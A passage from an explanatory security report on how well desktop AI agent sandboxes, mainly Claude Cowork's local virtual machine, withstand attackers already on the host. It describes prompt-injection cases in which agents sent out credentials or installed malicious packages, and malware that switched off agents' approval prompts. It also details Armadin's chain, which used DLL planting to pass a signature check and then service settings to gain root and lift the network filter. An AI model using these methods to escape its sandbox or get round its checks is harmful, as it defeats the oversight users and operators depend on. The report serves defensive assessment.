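# Can sandboxes for desktop AI agents withstand an attacker already on the machine?

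## What desktop agents and their sandboxes do

A desktop agent is a program on a person's computer that uses a language model to carry out tasks there as well as answer questions. The user describes an outcome, such as an expense report made from a folder of receipts. The program sends the model the request and the state of the work so far, the model replies with a next action, and the program performs that action and reports back to the model. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the task is finished. The actions available to the model are called its tools.

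Even a modest task needs several kinds of access. The receipts are files, so the agent must read and write files. The quickest way to total them is usually a short program that the model writes itself, so the agent also needs a command line, the text interface through which programs start other programs. It may need the network to look up an exchange rate or download a missing software library. Some applications can be used only through their windows and buttons. For these, a computer-use agent takes screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. Pluto Security, a company that reverse-engineered one such product, puts Microsoft's Copilot Actions and the open-ended agent OpenClaw in the same new category.

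The access that makes an agent useful also makes its mistakes more harmful, and outsiders can exploit it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup steps but also contained instructions to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Asking the user to approve each step is a weak remedy, since users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests. Vendors therefore also limit what the agent's code can reach, usually with a sandbox, regardless of what the model or the user decides.

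### Processes, accounts and virtual machines

Each running program, or process, runs under a user account that determines which files it may open and which other processes it may interfere with. A malicious program that someone starts by accident can therefore read most of what that person can read. Administrator rights (called root on macOS and Linux) lift most of these limits, so a process that has them can install system services or change security settings. Processes have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or make a network connection. The kernel also enforces the rules about accounts, so an attacker who controls it is not bound by them.

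The host is the user's real computer and operating system, on which the agent product runs. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent's code can reach. Some sandboxes rely on the host's kernel to block certain requests from a process. Others use a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that runs a second operating system, the guest, with its own kernel, accounts and disk. Software called the hypervisor keeps the guest separate from the host. Code in the guest can reach the host only through openings the designers made, such as a shared folder, or through a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of those openings. Someone can therefore have full administrator power inside the VM, known as guest root, without having any power over the host.

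A virtual machine protects the guest from the host much less than it protects the host from the guest. The hypervisor runs on the host, and the guest's disk is a file there. In an ordinary design, whoever controls the host's kernel can read the guest's memory, change its disk or shut it down. A program with only the user's rights can do less, and how much less depends on how well the product guards the disk file, the helper programs and the channel that carries commands into the guest.

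### Two directions of attack

An attack on a sandbox can therefore run outwards or inwards. In an outward attack, hostile code starts inside the sandbox and tries to reach the host. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI showed how to get out of the virtual machine of Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork and reach login keys on the host Mac. In an inward attack, the attacker already controls something on the host (local compromise) and uses it to command, alter or exploit the sandbox. This report covers inward attacks.

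Vendors designed most of these sandboxes to contain attacks that start inside them. Anthropic says it gave Cowork a virtual machine because the model may at some point misbehave, and the damage should then stop at the folders the user has chosen. Anthropic also lists conventional attacks on an agent's supporting software among the risks it considers, so it has thought about attacks from outside to some extent. But protections against attacks from inside may do nothing against attacks from outside. For example, a filter that stops sandboxed code from contacting an unknown server does not check who sent the code in.

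An attacker who can already run programs as the user often has no reason to attack the sandbox, because those programs can open the user's documents directly. Attacking the agent product is useful if it lets the attacker do something new or lowers the risk of discovery. Endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on a computer for signs of attack, normally cannot see inside a virtual machine, and Anthropic concedes that Cowork's virtual machine appears to such software as a single opaque process. Companies and researchers disagree about how much this matters. When the security firm Armadin reported an inward attack on Cowork in March 2026, Anthropic replied four days later that the report did not qualify because the attacker would already need to be running code on the host (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

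### Claude Cowork's local mode

Cowork is a good running example because both Anthropic and outsiders have described how it works in some detail. It is an agent for office work such as sorting files, building spreadsheets and summarising documents. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date its first preview, for macOS only, to 12 January 2026 and its general release on macOS and Windows to 9 April. The model has never run on the user's machine. In the local mode, it runs in the cloud while a virtual machine on the user's computer executes its tool calls, as Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg explained in a post reproduced in Willison's *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026).

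In the expense report example, the user attaches the folder of receipts in the Claude Desktop app and types the request. The agent loop, which runs in the app on the host, sends the request to the model and receives an action in reply. If the action is to read or write a file in the folder, the app performs it directly on the host, subject to its own permission rules. If the action is a shell command or a model-written program, the app passes it to a Linux virtual machine over a control channel, the local connection through which the app tells the sandbox what to run. The program adds up the receipts inside the virtual machine and saves a spreadsheet to the shared folder, which puts the file on the user's real disk. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the virtual machine runs on Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and on Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, on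 Windows. The Windows version also depends on a background service, and Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists a stopped service as one cause of an error message that users may see when they start a local session. While the virtual machine is unavailable, the file and web tools keep working, but shell commands and code do not run.

The first version of Cowork also ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved the loop to the host because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and with the loop on the host the agent can still respond and help find the fault. The company judged the loss of security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code that the model runs. That is reasonable for attacks by such code on anything outside the virtual machine. However, the model's file tools are now confined by checks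 in the app instead of by the hypervisor. The change also put more of the trusted computing base (all the parts that must behave correctly for the sandbox's protection to hold) on the host, within reach of an attacker there. How much this adds to the risk in practice is less clear, because the app that started and commanded the virtual machine was always on the host.

Four kinds of limit apply to code inside the guest, and each of them leaves something open.

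The first is the choice of folders. Only folders that the user attaches appear inside the virtual machine, along with working space and some reference files that the app supplies. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, written for reviewers of the app's edition for US government agencies, specifies that the sandbox receives the entire attached folder and that changes go straight to disk. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Administrators can restrict which folders users may attach, and the app checks where each shortcut leads, so a link inside a permitted folder cannot lead out of it. Anthropic advises administrators against allowing the home folder, since it holds login keys and the scripts that run when a command line opens.

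The user's main credentials stay in the host's protected store. The guest receives a token that is valid only for the session and that Anthropic can revoke separately.

A filter checks outbound traffic against a list of permitted addresses. When Pluto Security tested this on a Mac, programs in the guest could not open their own network connections and had to go through a proxy, an intermediary that checked each destination against the list. Checking the destination did not stop one reported attack, in which a malicious file in the shared folder contained an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account and hidden instructions to upload the user's files there. The filter let the upload through because Anthropic's address has to be on the list. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts traffic to that address only if it carries the session's own token.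 According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the network settings on those plans do not cover web search, web fetch or connectors (links to outside services such as email). In the government edition, the list does apply to web fetch.

Finally, each session has its own Linux user account inside the guest, which keeps one task's files separate from another's, and the guest restricts which requests a session's processes may make of its kernel. Pluto Security examined the earlier version, in which the agent loop still ran in the guest, and found that the main service there ran as root with several standard hardening options switched off. The firm concluded that the virtual machine itself is the boundary. Anthropic gives a similar account. It counts six isolation mechanisms, two of which operate outside the guest's kernel and would survive an agent that gained guest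 root, and it says it deliberately kept the other four minimal.

### Computer use on the real desktop

None of these limits covers computer use, in which Cowork takes screenshots and clicks and types in the user's real programs. Anthropic states in *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Cowork uses the screen as a last resort, after connectors and the browser, because working through windows is slower and more prone to error.

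Different safeguards apply to computer use. The app asks permission before the agent uses each application, blocks some sensitive ones, such as trading platforms, by default, and scans for signs of prompt injection. An approved application can still open one that the user never approved, such as when the agent clicks a link in an email program and a browser opens. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* adds that computer use can change or delete files outside the attached folders through approved applications, and that Cowork's usual confirmation before a permanent deletion does not apply.

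Browsing also happens on the host. Pluto Security found that the Chrome extension operated the user's ordinary browser profile, with its saved logins. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* now lists a browser built into the desktop app as the default, with Chrome as an option. An assessment of only the virtual machine therefore does not cover these features. They matter especially for local compromise, because a hostile program already on the desktop can put text on the screen for the model to read.

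### Where Cowork runs now

Anthropic introduced cloud sessions on 7 July 2026. In a cloud session, the agent loop and the virtual machine both run on Anthropic's servers, in an environment that the company destroys when the session ends. Rieseberg said the change was made because the local virtual machine took up disk space, drained the battery and slowed the computer, and because users complained that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

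Since 6 October 2026, all new Cowork tasks on the individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) have run in the cloud. Anthropic removed the setting that kept work on the user's computer, and users cannot switch back. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, they can continue tasks already started locally, but their scheduled tasks move to the cloud. As of early December 2026, the local mode survives mainly in organisations, and the arrangements vary by edition. For example, the table includes a version of Claude Desktop for customers who get the model through another provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, and this version still runs Cowork's shell commands in the local virtual machine.

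| Plan or edition | Where new Cowork tasks run | Local mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra | Cloud | Only for tasks begun before 6 October |
| Team | Cloud by default | Available |
| Enterprise | Local by default; an owner can enable the cloud | Available |
| Enterprise with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law | Local | The only option |
| Government edition | Local | The only option for model-written code |
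| Claude Desktop with another model provider | Local | Standard |

The Team and Enterprise rows have one exception. Anthropic is merging Cowork with its ordinary chat, and tasks in the merged interface run only in the cloud. Organisations have this interface only if they have turned it on.

In organisations that keep the local mode, administrators can now run their own endpoint detection sensor inside the virtual machine, which partly addresses the visibility problem. The feature is in beta on macOS and Windows.

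The move to the cloud puts the virtual machine out of reach of an attacker on the user's computer. But the desktop app still has to open files in attached folders, run connectors installed on the computer, and operate the browser or the screen for cloud sessions. The app handles those requests on the host, where a local attacker can still try to interfere. People on individual plans who want new work to stay on their own machine have to use Claude Code, which on macOS and Linux confines commands with restrictions built into the operating system instead of a virtual machine.

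## Setting the attacker's starting point

Whether a sandbox can be trusted depends on what the attacker controls before attacking it, so an assessment must first specify that starting point exactly. For example, a hostile web page can affect the virtual machine in Cowork's local mode only if some program on the computer accepts the page's requests, but an attacker who controls the host's kernel can read the virtual machine's memory directly.

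Sandbox designers usually assume that the attacker starts inside the sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on macOS and treats the agent itself as the adversary, with full privileges inside the sandbox. At the boundary with the host, it considers threats in only one direction, "from the sandbox towards the host". *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox and assumes that the host's kernel, the agent program and the supervisor (the process that enforces some of the rules) all behave correctly. It excludes privileged attackers on the machine. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) both assume an attacker who can put text in front of the agent but has no direct access to the host.

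These assumptions are reasonable for research on model-written code or prompt injection, but good results under them don't show whether a sandbox can withstand inward attacks. Sandlock's assumptions also exclude some attackers without administrator rights. Its supervisor runs without those rights, so ordinary malware in the same account may be able to interfere with it.

### Six starting positions

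Six starting positions cover most cases that matter for a desktop agent. Each has its own baseline, which is what the attacker could already do if no agent product were installed.

The weakest attacker controls only a web page that can reach services on the computer. Many programs run small servers that accept connections only from the same machine, through an address called localhost. The browser runs on that machine, so a page can try to send requests to these servers, although some browsers now ask the user first. The page cannot open files or start programs by itself, so what it can do depends on how strictly the local server checks requests. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Nx package* describes a case, not involving an agent, in which a local server belonging to Nx, a popular tool for building software projects, let any website that a developer visited read its replies. This usually exposed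 information about the project, and in rare cases it let the page run commands. Anthropic advises agent developers to be as suspicious of requests to a local server as of requests from the internet.

An attacker may instead control a file or project that the agent opens, such as an emailed document or a copied code repository. Without an agent, a document does little unless the program that opens it has a flaw. A software project is more dangerous, because building it or installing the packages it needs can run the attacker's code. Normally the developer has to start that step, but some agent products have let project files take effect sooner. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the project's settings defined a hook, a command that the product runs automatically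 at a set moment. Claude Code read those settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by postponing the reading of settings until the user accepts. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48124* describes a related flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor. Versions before 3.0.0 ran a project's hook commands without separate approval when the agent finished a turn.

An attacker whose code runs under the user's account can already read and change most of the user's documents, copy login keys stored in files, contact outside servers and arrange to start again at the next login, but cannot install system services or open other people's private files. These limits vary somewhat between programs under the same account. For example, macOS asks for permission before a program reads the Documents folder or records the screen, and some applications run in their own sandboxes.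 An assessor should record both the account and the program running the attacker's code. Desktop agents are especially exposed to this attacker because the app and its settings normally belong to the user's account.

Code running under another ordinary account might belong to a second person who uses the computer or to a compromised background service. It can use the network, read files that are open to everyone and connect to local services that do not check who is calling. It normally cannot open the private files of the agent's user, so it has less power over the agent than malware in that user's own account. It can still run arbitrary programs, which a web page cannot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "another local principal", meaning any other account or program with its own identity on the machine, could take control of an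 uncompromised agent. The warning is based on the Nx attack of August 2025, described below, in which the malware ran in the victims' own accounts, so applying it to separate accounts is an extrapolation.

An attacker with administrator rights gains little from the agent, because an administrator can already read every user's files, install services, replace the agent product and often turn off security software. Modern operating systems do restrict even administrators in some ways. For example, macOS stops root from altering protected system files, and Windows by default blocks drivers that lack an approved signature.

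An attacker who has overcome those restrictions controls the system software below the sandbox: the kernel, the hypervisor or the firmware that starts the machine. This attacker can read the memory of any program or ordinary virtual machine and can falsify what security software reports. The attacker still cannot access data that never reaches the computer, or some keys held in a separate security chip.

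Attackers can also move from one position to another. If the agent product makes the move possible, the assessor should report the move as the finding and record where it began. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a move from a web page to code running as the user. A website can save a text file to the Downloads folder without a click, but the file does nothing without an agent. The security company Forever found one such file on a customer's computer, containing instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In Forever's tests, Codex installed the malicious package named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code was harder to fool, but a different file led it to send its requests, along with the user's login token, to the researchers' server in about half of attempts.

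Both attacks work only if someone starts the agent in the Downloads folder, as about half of Forever's customers do. The researchers showed that a file could get onto the computer from a website, but nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer.

### Added gain

Once the starting position is fixed, the assessor can work out how much the agent product helps the attacker. For a starting position p, let W(p) be the set of actions open to the attacker on a computer with the product installed. Let O(p) be the set open to the same attacker on the same computer without it. The added gain is

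G(p) = W(p) − O(p),

that is, every action in W(p) that is missing from O(p).

The two sets have to describe the same attacker and otherwise identical computers. If a developer already runs other virtual machines, an agent that brings one more may give the attacker little. The attacker also tends to gain less when starting from a stronger position. Someone who controls only a web page gains a great deal by getting the agent to read the user's files, whereas an administrator gains nothing. For this reason, vendors often refuse to count attacks that begin with local code, and they are right about some findings.

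The result also depends on how the assessor describes each action. If both sets contain "run a program", the subtraction removes it, even if security software can monitor the program in only one case. A plain list of actions therefore misses gains in authority, persistence and concealment.

An agent may hold authority, meaning the right to do something, that malware in the same account lacks. macOS grants permission to record the screen or control other programs app by app, so an agent app with these permissions can do things that newly arrived malware cannot. The agent may also have access through its connectors to the user's email or a company database. Malware that can direct the agent can use all of this. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it misuses its legitimate rights on someone else's behalf.

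Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) reports a laboratory test of a related idea by the security firm Darktrace. The researchers started from a developer's compromised machine on a simulated company network and took the Claude credentials that the user's tools had left there. They then gave Claude Code nine jobs in plain English through text files stored on Anthropic's platform. The agent mapped the network, found an account that a leaked password would open, and sent a 1 GB file out through Anthropic's file service.

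Malware could have done all of this without an agent, but using the agent gave the attack concealment as well as authority. Every instruction and result passed through the address that Claude Code normally contacts, so the traffic looked like a coding agent at work. The attacker could open the text store with a standard API key (a secret string that identifies a program to an online service), but not with the tokens issued when a user signs in. Darktrace has not seen the technique in a real attack.

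Survival across restarts is the attacker's ability to keep working after the user reboots or closes the program. A worm called Mini Shai Hulud, which spread through more than 170 software packages from 11 May 2026, wrote hooks into the settings of Claude Code and the editor VS Code. According to Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud*, the worm ran again whenever the editor launched. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that hooks often run outside the agent's sandbox.

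Malware that runs as the user can already survive a restart by adding itself to the programs that start at login, so an agent's settings mainly give it one more place to hide. An attacker who can only plant text gains more. Anthropic expects a growing problem with instructions that reach an agent's memory, its standing instruction files or the saved state of a scheduled task, because the agent reloads them each time it starts. In Forever's test, Codex changed settings that applied to the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

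Concealment is anything that makes an action harder to notice, such as Darktrace's ordinary-looking traffic or a virtual machine that endpoint detection software cannot monitor. It is the easiest of the three to dismiss, because the attacker may only be doing things that were already possible. It can still be the most serious for a company that relies on detecting intruders quickly.

### A worked example

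Suppose malware is running on a company's Windows laptop as a user without administrator rights. Cowork is installed in its local mode. Endpoint detection software runs on the host, but nobody has installed the optional sensor inside the virtual machine.

| Action | Without Cowork | With Cowork | Added gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's own login keys | Yes | Yes | None |
| Start again after a reboot | Yes | Yes | None as an action |
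| Create a file owned by the SYSTEM account in a folder of the attacker's choice | No | Yes, before version 1.3834.0 | A new action |
| Run code that the host's security software cannot inspect | Difficult | Yes, inside the virtual machine | Concealment |

The malware can open the key files directly, so a demonstration that starts with this access and ends with the same keys shows no added gain, however many of Cowork's protections it defeats.

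SYSTEM is the built-in account under which Windows runs its most trusted services, and ordinary users cannot create files as SYSTEM. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how Cowork made this possible. The background service that manages the virtual machine ran as SYSTEM and created files in a folder that the user could alter. It did not check that the folder was real, so a link in its place could redirect a new file anywhere on the disk. INCIBE rates the flaw as high severity because an attacker could use it to gain privileges, so it could have helped malware in the user's account reach the administrator position. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.3834.0, and this row shows no gain on any later version.

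The last row is less clear-cut. Malware can bring its own virtual machine, but the large download or the unfamiliar program may attract attention. Cowork's virtual machine is already on the laptop, and the company expects it to run. Armadin ran its own code inside that virtual machine on a version later than 1.3834.0, but Anthropic rejected its report because the attack needed code on the host. A sensor inside the virtual machine would reduce the attacker's advantage from using it.

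### How attackers get partial control

Attackers often reach one of the weaker positions without going any further. The Nx incident is the clearest case involving AI tools. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the incident, reports that they had stolen the team's publishing token. Nx has about 6 million installs a week, and the malicious versions were available for four hours. npm removed some companion packages only the next morning, according to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *MAL-2025-41439* (2025).

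The malware ran automatically on installation, with the rights of whoever installed the package. It collected login tokens and other secrets and published them in a repository under the victim's own GitHub account. Some victims had no projects that used Nx. The malware ran when they opened their editor, because an extension called Nx Console fetched the latest release of Nx to check its version number.

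The malware also looked for three AI command-line tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It turned off the usual approval prompts in any it found and asked them to search the disk for interesting files. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the attack exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users and that about half of the victims had at least one of the tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its requests, even with the approval prompts off. The AI search led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files it examined, compared with more than 2,000 in the leak as a whole.

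The AI tools therefore added little to what the malware could already do. The malware ran as the user, so it could open the same files without the tools, and its own code collected most of the valuable material. But these results date from August 2025, and the agent in Darktrace's November 2026 test carried out a longer and harder series of tasks.

Attackers again reached the user's account through a developer's tools in October 2026. For about 11 hours on the 29th, Cursor's marketplace carried a malicious version of the Claude Code extension, which Cursor said Anthropic had not developed. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) explains that an extension has the permissions of the editor and the person using it, so the attacker's code could reach the user's files immediately. The code added a key for remote login and set itself to restart after a reboot.

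Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that at most 5,000 users were affected. On many of their computers, the attackers could run code as the user but could not log in, because remote login depends on a system service that is often off. Turning it on takes administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows machines.

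An attacker may not need any code on the computer. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, an email that looked like an ordinary request for help contained a malicious prompt ready to paste, and Claude Code sent out a colleague's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably it worked once pasted, not how often employees would be fooled.

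Anthropic's safeguards in the model check for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had typed the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have helped, such as a network filter to block the upload or a file restriction to keep the credentials out of reach.

The agent helped the attacker less in this exercise than it first appears. Without it, the same sender could have asked the employee to run an ordinary script, and Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done what the agent did. The agent did let the attacker put the request in plain language, which an employee may find less suspicious than a script from a stranger.

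## Checking who can send commands to the sandbox

When an attacker is already on the machine, the first thing to inspect is the control channel, which carries commands to the sandbox. A host program that can use this channel doesn't need a flaw in the virtual machine, because the virtual machine runs whatever arrives through it. The vendor has also usually written the channel for the product, and weaknesses tend to be in such custom code. Anthropic reports that across its agent products, the hypervisors and other standard parts held up, while the parts its own engineers built around them had the flaws.

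### How commands reach the sandbox

On Windows, a local service called CoworkVMService manages Cowork's virtual machine. A local service is a program that runs in the background and carries out requests from other programs on the same computer. Anthropic tells IT departments that installing the package requires an administrator, because the installer has to register this service.

Many services listen at localhost, which web pages can also try to reach. The alternative on Windows is a named pipe, a connection that one program creates and others open by name. The security company Synacktiv notes that all processes on a machine share the same pipe names and can list them, so an obscure name doesn't hide a pipe. But web pages cannot open pipes, so pipes are safer against the weakest attacker.

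By default, a Windows named pipe gives full control to the system account, administrators and the account that created it, and everyone else can only read, according to Microsoft's *Named Pipe Security and Access Rights*. A service running as SYSTEM therefore has to relax the defaults before an app in the user's account can send it anything, and an assessor should check how far it relaxed them. Admitting only the signed-in user keeps out every other ordinary account. *Enterprise Risk Assessment*, an independent researcher's paper on Claude Desktop and Cowork, lists a SYSTEM service whose pipe every account could write to.

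*Reversing Claude CoWork*, an analysis begun in January 2026, found that in the macOS version of Cowork, the desktop app itself started the virtual machine and held the connection to it, with no separate service for other programs to call. The attack described below therefore applies only to Windows.

### What a service can learn about its caller

The simplest check is which user account the caller is running under. The operating system can report the account at the other end of a pipe, and the caller cannot forge the answer. This check can block other users' programs, but malware running as the user passes it because the agent app runs under the same account.

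The service further restricts access by checking the calling program's code signature, a cryptographic seal that a publisher puts on a program file. The service finds the file that the calling process started from, then verifies that it comes from the expected publisher and is unaltered. Malware cannot produce the publisher's seal, even when it runs in the user's own account.

The seal covers only the file, but a running process also contains code from many other files, including shared libraries, known on Windows as DLLs. Microsoft's *Triaging a DLL planting vulnerability* (2018) explains that when a program asks for a library without giving its full location, Windows looks in the folder the program started from before it looks in the system folder. This is safe as long as only administrators can write to the program's folder. If the user can write there, malware in the user's account can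 put its own library in the folder under the expected name. The malware's code then runs inside the signed process, and checking the calling program's signature does not reveal it.

A service can also require a secret token, a long random string that the legitimate client received earlier. A correct token proves only that the caller has the string. If the app keeps it in a file that the user can read, malware running as the user can read it too.

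The value of each check depends on the starting position:

| Check | Web page in the user's browser | Program in another ordinary account | Malware in the user's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Passes, because the browser runs as the user | Fails | Passes |
| Code signature | Fails, because the browser is another company's program | Passes only if it can run inside a signed program | Passes only if it can run inside a signed program |
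| Secret token | Passes only if it steals the token | Passes only if the token's file is open to other accounts | Passes if it can read the token from a file or from the app's memory |

Combining checks helps against the first two attackers. If a pipe admits only the signed-in user and also requires a signature, a program in another account fails even if it has gotten into a signed process. If the pipe admits everyone, the signature check is the only protection. Malware in the user's own account is harder to exclude because it can interfere with the program the service is meant to accept.

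### Armadin's attack on Cowork

Armadin, led by Mandiant's founder Kevin Mandia, set out to run code quietly as root in Cowork's virtual machine, with no limits on its network traffic. It tested Claude Desktop for Windows version 1.9255.2.0. The fullest published account is SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), dated 1 July. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) summarises that article, so it is not independent confirmation.

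On the host, CoworkVMService accepted requests through a named pipe, and only from programs that Anthropic had signed. The researchers had to get past this check and then the limits inside the guest, including the session's unprivileged Linux user and the list of permitted domains.

The researchers started with code already running on the host. They could not forge Anthropic's signature, so they used claude.exe, a program Anthropic had signed. It looked for one of Windows's libraries in its own folder first, and a substitute library they put there ran inside the signed process. The service checked the process, found Anthropic's signature and accepted its requests.

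How serious the finding is depends partly on which account the researchers' code ran under, which SiliconANGLE does not specify. An ordinary user's account would be enough if the user could write to the folder containing the signed program. Anthropic's current checklist for Windows administrators describes such a program, a signed helper also named claude.exe that the standard installation places in each user's profile.

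Once the service accepted Armadin's client, Armadin still had to work out the service's commands, which Anthropic had not documented. Armadin reconstructed them from the service's log files and error messages. The command that starts a process in the virtual machine had two settings that the service passed to the guest without inspecting them.

One determined which user the process would run as. The guest normally created a new unprivileged user for each command. A setting for resuming earlier work skipped that step and let the caller name any existing user, including root. Armadin's process ran as root with every special right Linux can grant and without the confinement profile that sessions normally have. The researchers used it to leave the session's sandbox and reach the rest of the virtual machine.

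The other setting replaced the list of permitted domains for that one command. The service accepted an entry that matched every address, which switched the network filter off. Armadin confirmed this by reaching an outside server that the default configuration blocks.

A single request could use both settings. In the final demonstration, the researchers became root, left the session's sandbox and sent the virtual machine's password file to a server they controlled, which showed that both kinds of limit had failed. The file listed accounts in the virtual machine, so it did not give them the user's passwords on the host.

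The "full sandbox escape" in the headline was a move from one session's confinement to the whole virtual machine. Armadin did not break Hyper-V or reach the host from the guest. It had been on the host from the start, which is why Anthropic declined to treat the chain as a vulnerability. SiliconANGLE does not report that Anthropic disputed the technical findings.

### A rule that only the client enforced

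Each client was supposed to see only its own session, but the service relied on the client to follow that rule. Anthropic's own app followed it because it had no need to request another session's user or an unlimited network.

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation decides what that caller may do. CoworkVMService authenticated its callers with some care but did almost nothing to authorise their requests. A valid signature was enough to run any command as any user with any network access, so when the signature check failed to stop an attacker, no further check limited the damage.

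The guest could have refused both settings, but it applied them too. The analysis of the macOS version similarly found that the host passed requests on and left the guest to validate them. The guest is a sensible place to catch malformed requests, but it cannot distinguish a well-formed request to run as root sent by the real app from one sent by an impostor, because both arrive over the same connection from the host.

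The macOS analysis also found that all Cowork sessions shared one virtual machine. If the Windows version did the same, the Linux accounts were the main separation between one task's files and another's, and a caller who could choose the account could read other sessions' working files without becoming root.

Even a limit that withstands guest root can fail if a caller on the host can ask the service to lift it.

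The fix has to change who chooses the values of the two settings. Anthropic could not simply delete the settings, because both are needed. A resumed task has to run as the user who owns its files, and permitted domains differ between organisations, so the guest has to get the list from somewhere.

### Repairs and their limits

The most important repair is for the service to choose the user and the network policy itself. It could record which Linux user it created for each session, allow the session to resume only as that user, and refuse requests for root. It could read the permitted domains from a place that only administrators can change, and let a caller shorten the list but never extend it. Both of Armadin's requests would then have failed, even though they came from an apparently valid client.

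Cowork's cloud sessions already follow this pattern for network traffic. Anthropic says everything leaving a cloud sandbox passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass. Each session also has its own sandbox, so there is no shared machine where an attacker could switch users.

Having the service make the decisions offers limited protection on a local machine. An attacker who gets past the caller check can still start an ordinary session and run code in it, and the host's security software can't detect that code unless the company has installed a sensor in the guest. Someone other than the user also has to set the network policy. The IT department can do this on a managed company laptop, but on a home computer the user usually decides, so malware acting as the user may be able to make the same choice through the app's normal settings.

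Per-session tokens would restore the separation between clients. When a client starts a session, the service gives it a random secret token and requires that token with every later request about the session. A client without the token could not act in another client's session. Tokens would not stop an impostor from opening a new session and receiving a valid token. They also fail if malware can read the token from the real app's memory, which programs in the same Windows account can often do.

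The vendor can also stop its signed programs from loading foreign libraries. Microsoft's *Dynamic-Link Library Security* advises developers to specify the full path of each library or to restrict the folders that Windows searches. Windows also has a setting that removes the riskiest folders from a program's default search, according to Microsoft. These measures would have blocked the particular route that Armadin used.

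A restriction that a program applies when it starts comes too late for libraries that Windows loads before the program's first instruction runs, so developers have to protect those separately. Older releases also keep their valid signatures after the vendor fixes the current one, so a service that accepts anything signed by the vendor will accept an old, vulnerable copy unless it also checks the version. Company policies can have the same gap. Anthropic recommends that administrators who restrict which programs may run allow Claude Desktop by publisher and for any version, so that updates do not break the rule, but such a rule also permits old releases.

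Caller checks alone are hard to rely on, as a case from outside AI shows. The security company Quarkslab found that an attacker could gain higher privileges on a computer by sending commands over a named pipe to K7, an antivirus product. K7 released a patch that checked the caller and blocked requests from unapproved programs, but Quarkslab got around it and two further patches. K7's product is a different kind of software from Cowork, but both assumed that a request is safe if the program sending it passes a check.

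A stronger design runs the controller, the part of the app that sends commands to the service, under a separate account. The pipe can then accept connections only from that account. Malware running as the user cannot read the controller's memory or put a library in its folder, provided that the folder's permissions are set correctly. Cowork's virtual machine already runs under a dedicated Windows account, which separates its process from the user's programs but doesn't control who can send it commands.

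A separate controller still has to take instructions from the user's app, since the user types the task there. The attacker can therefore try to impersonate the app to the controller. The design helps only if the controller accepts a narrow range of requests, such as starting a task in an approved folder, and refuses requests that choose the user or network. The controller is also another program with its own rights and possible flaws. The product's SYSTEM service has already had a flaw that let ordinary users create files where they should not.

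The most important of these fixes is having the service make its own decisions about user and network, because that still works after the caller check fails. The others make impersonation harder, but a vendor that adopts only those is relying on no one finding another way into a signed program.

Anthropic's support pages still list CoworkVMService as necessary for local sessions on Windows, but Claude Desktop has moved to version 2 since Armadin's test. An assessor should therefore repeat the inspection on the installed version to find out whether the two settings are still open.

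### When the caller is a web page

Armadin needed to run code on the host, but a web page can reach a control channel with weaker checks. In February 2026, the security company Oasis Security reported such a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and named it ClawJacked (The Hacker News, 2026).

OpenClaw is built around a gateway, a local server that handles logins, stores the configuration and directs the agent. Other devices can register with the gateway and offer it abilities such as running commands or using a camera. By default the gateway accepts connections only from localhost, and it requires either a password or a long random token.

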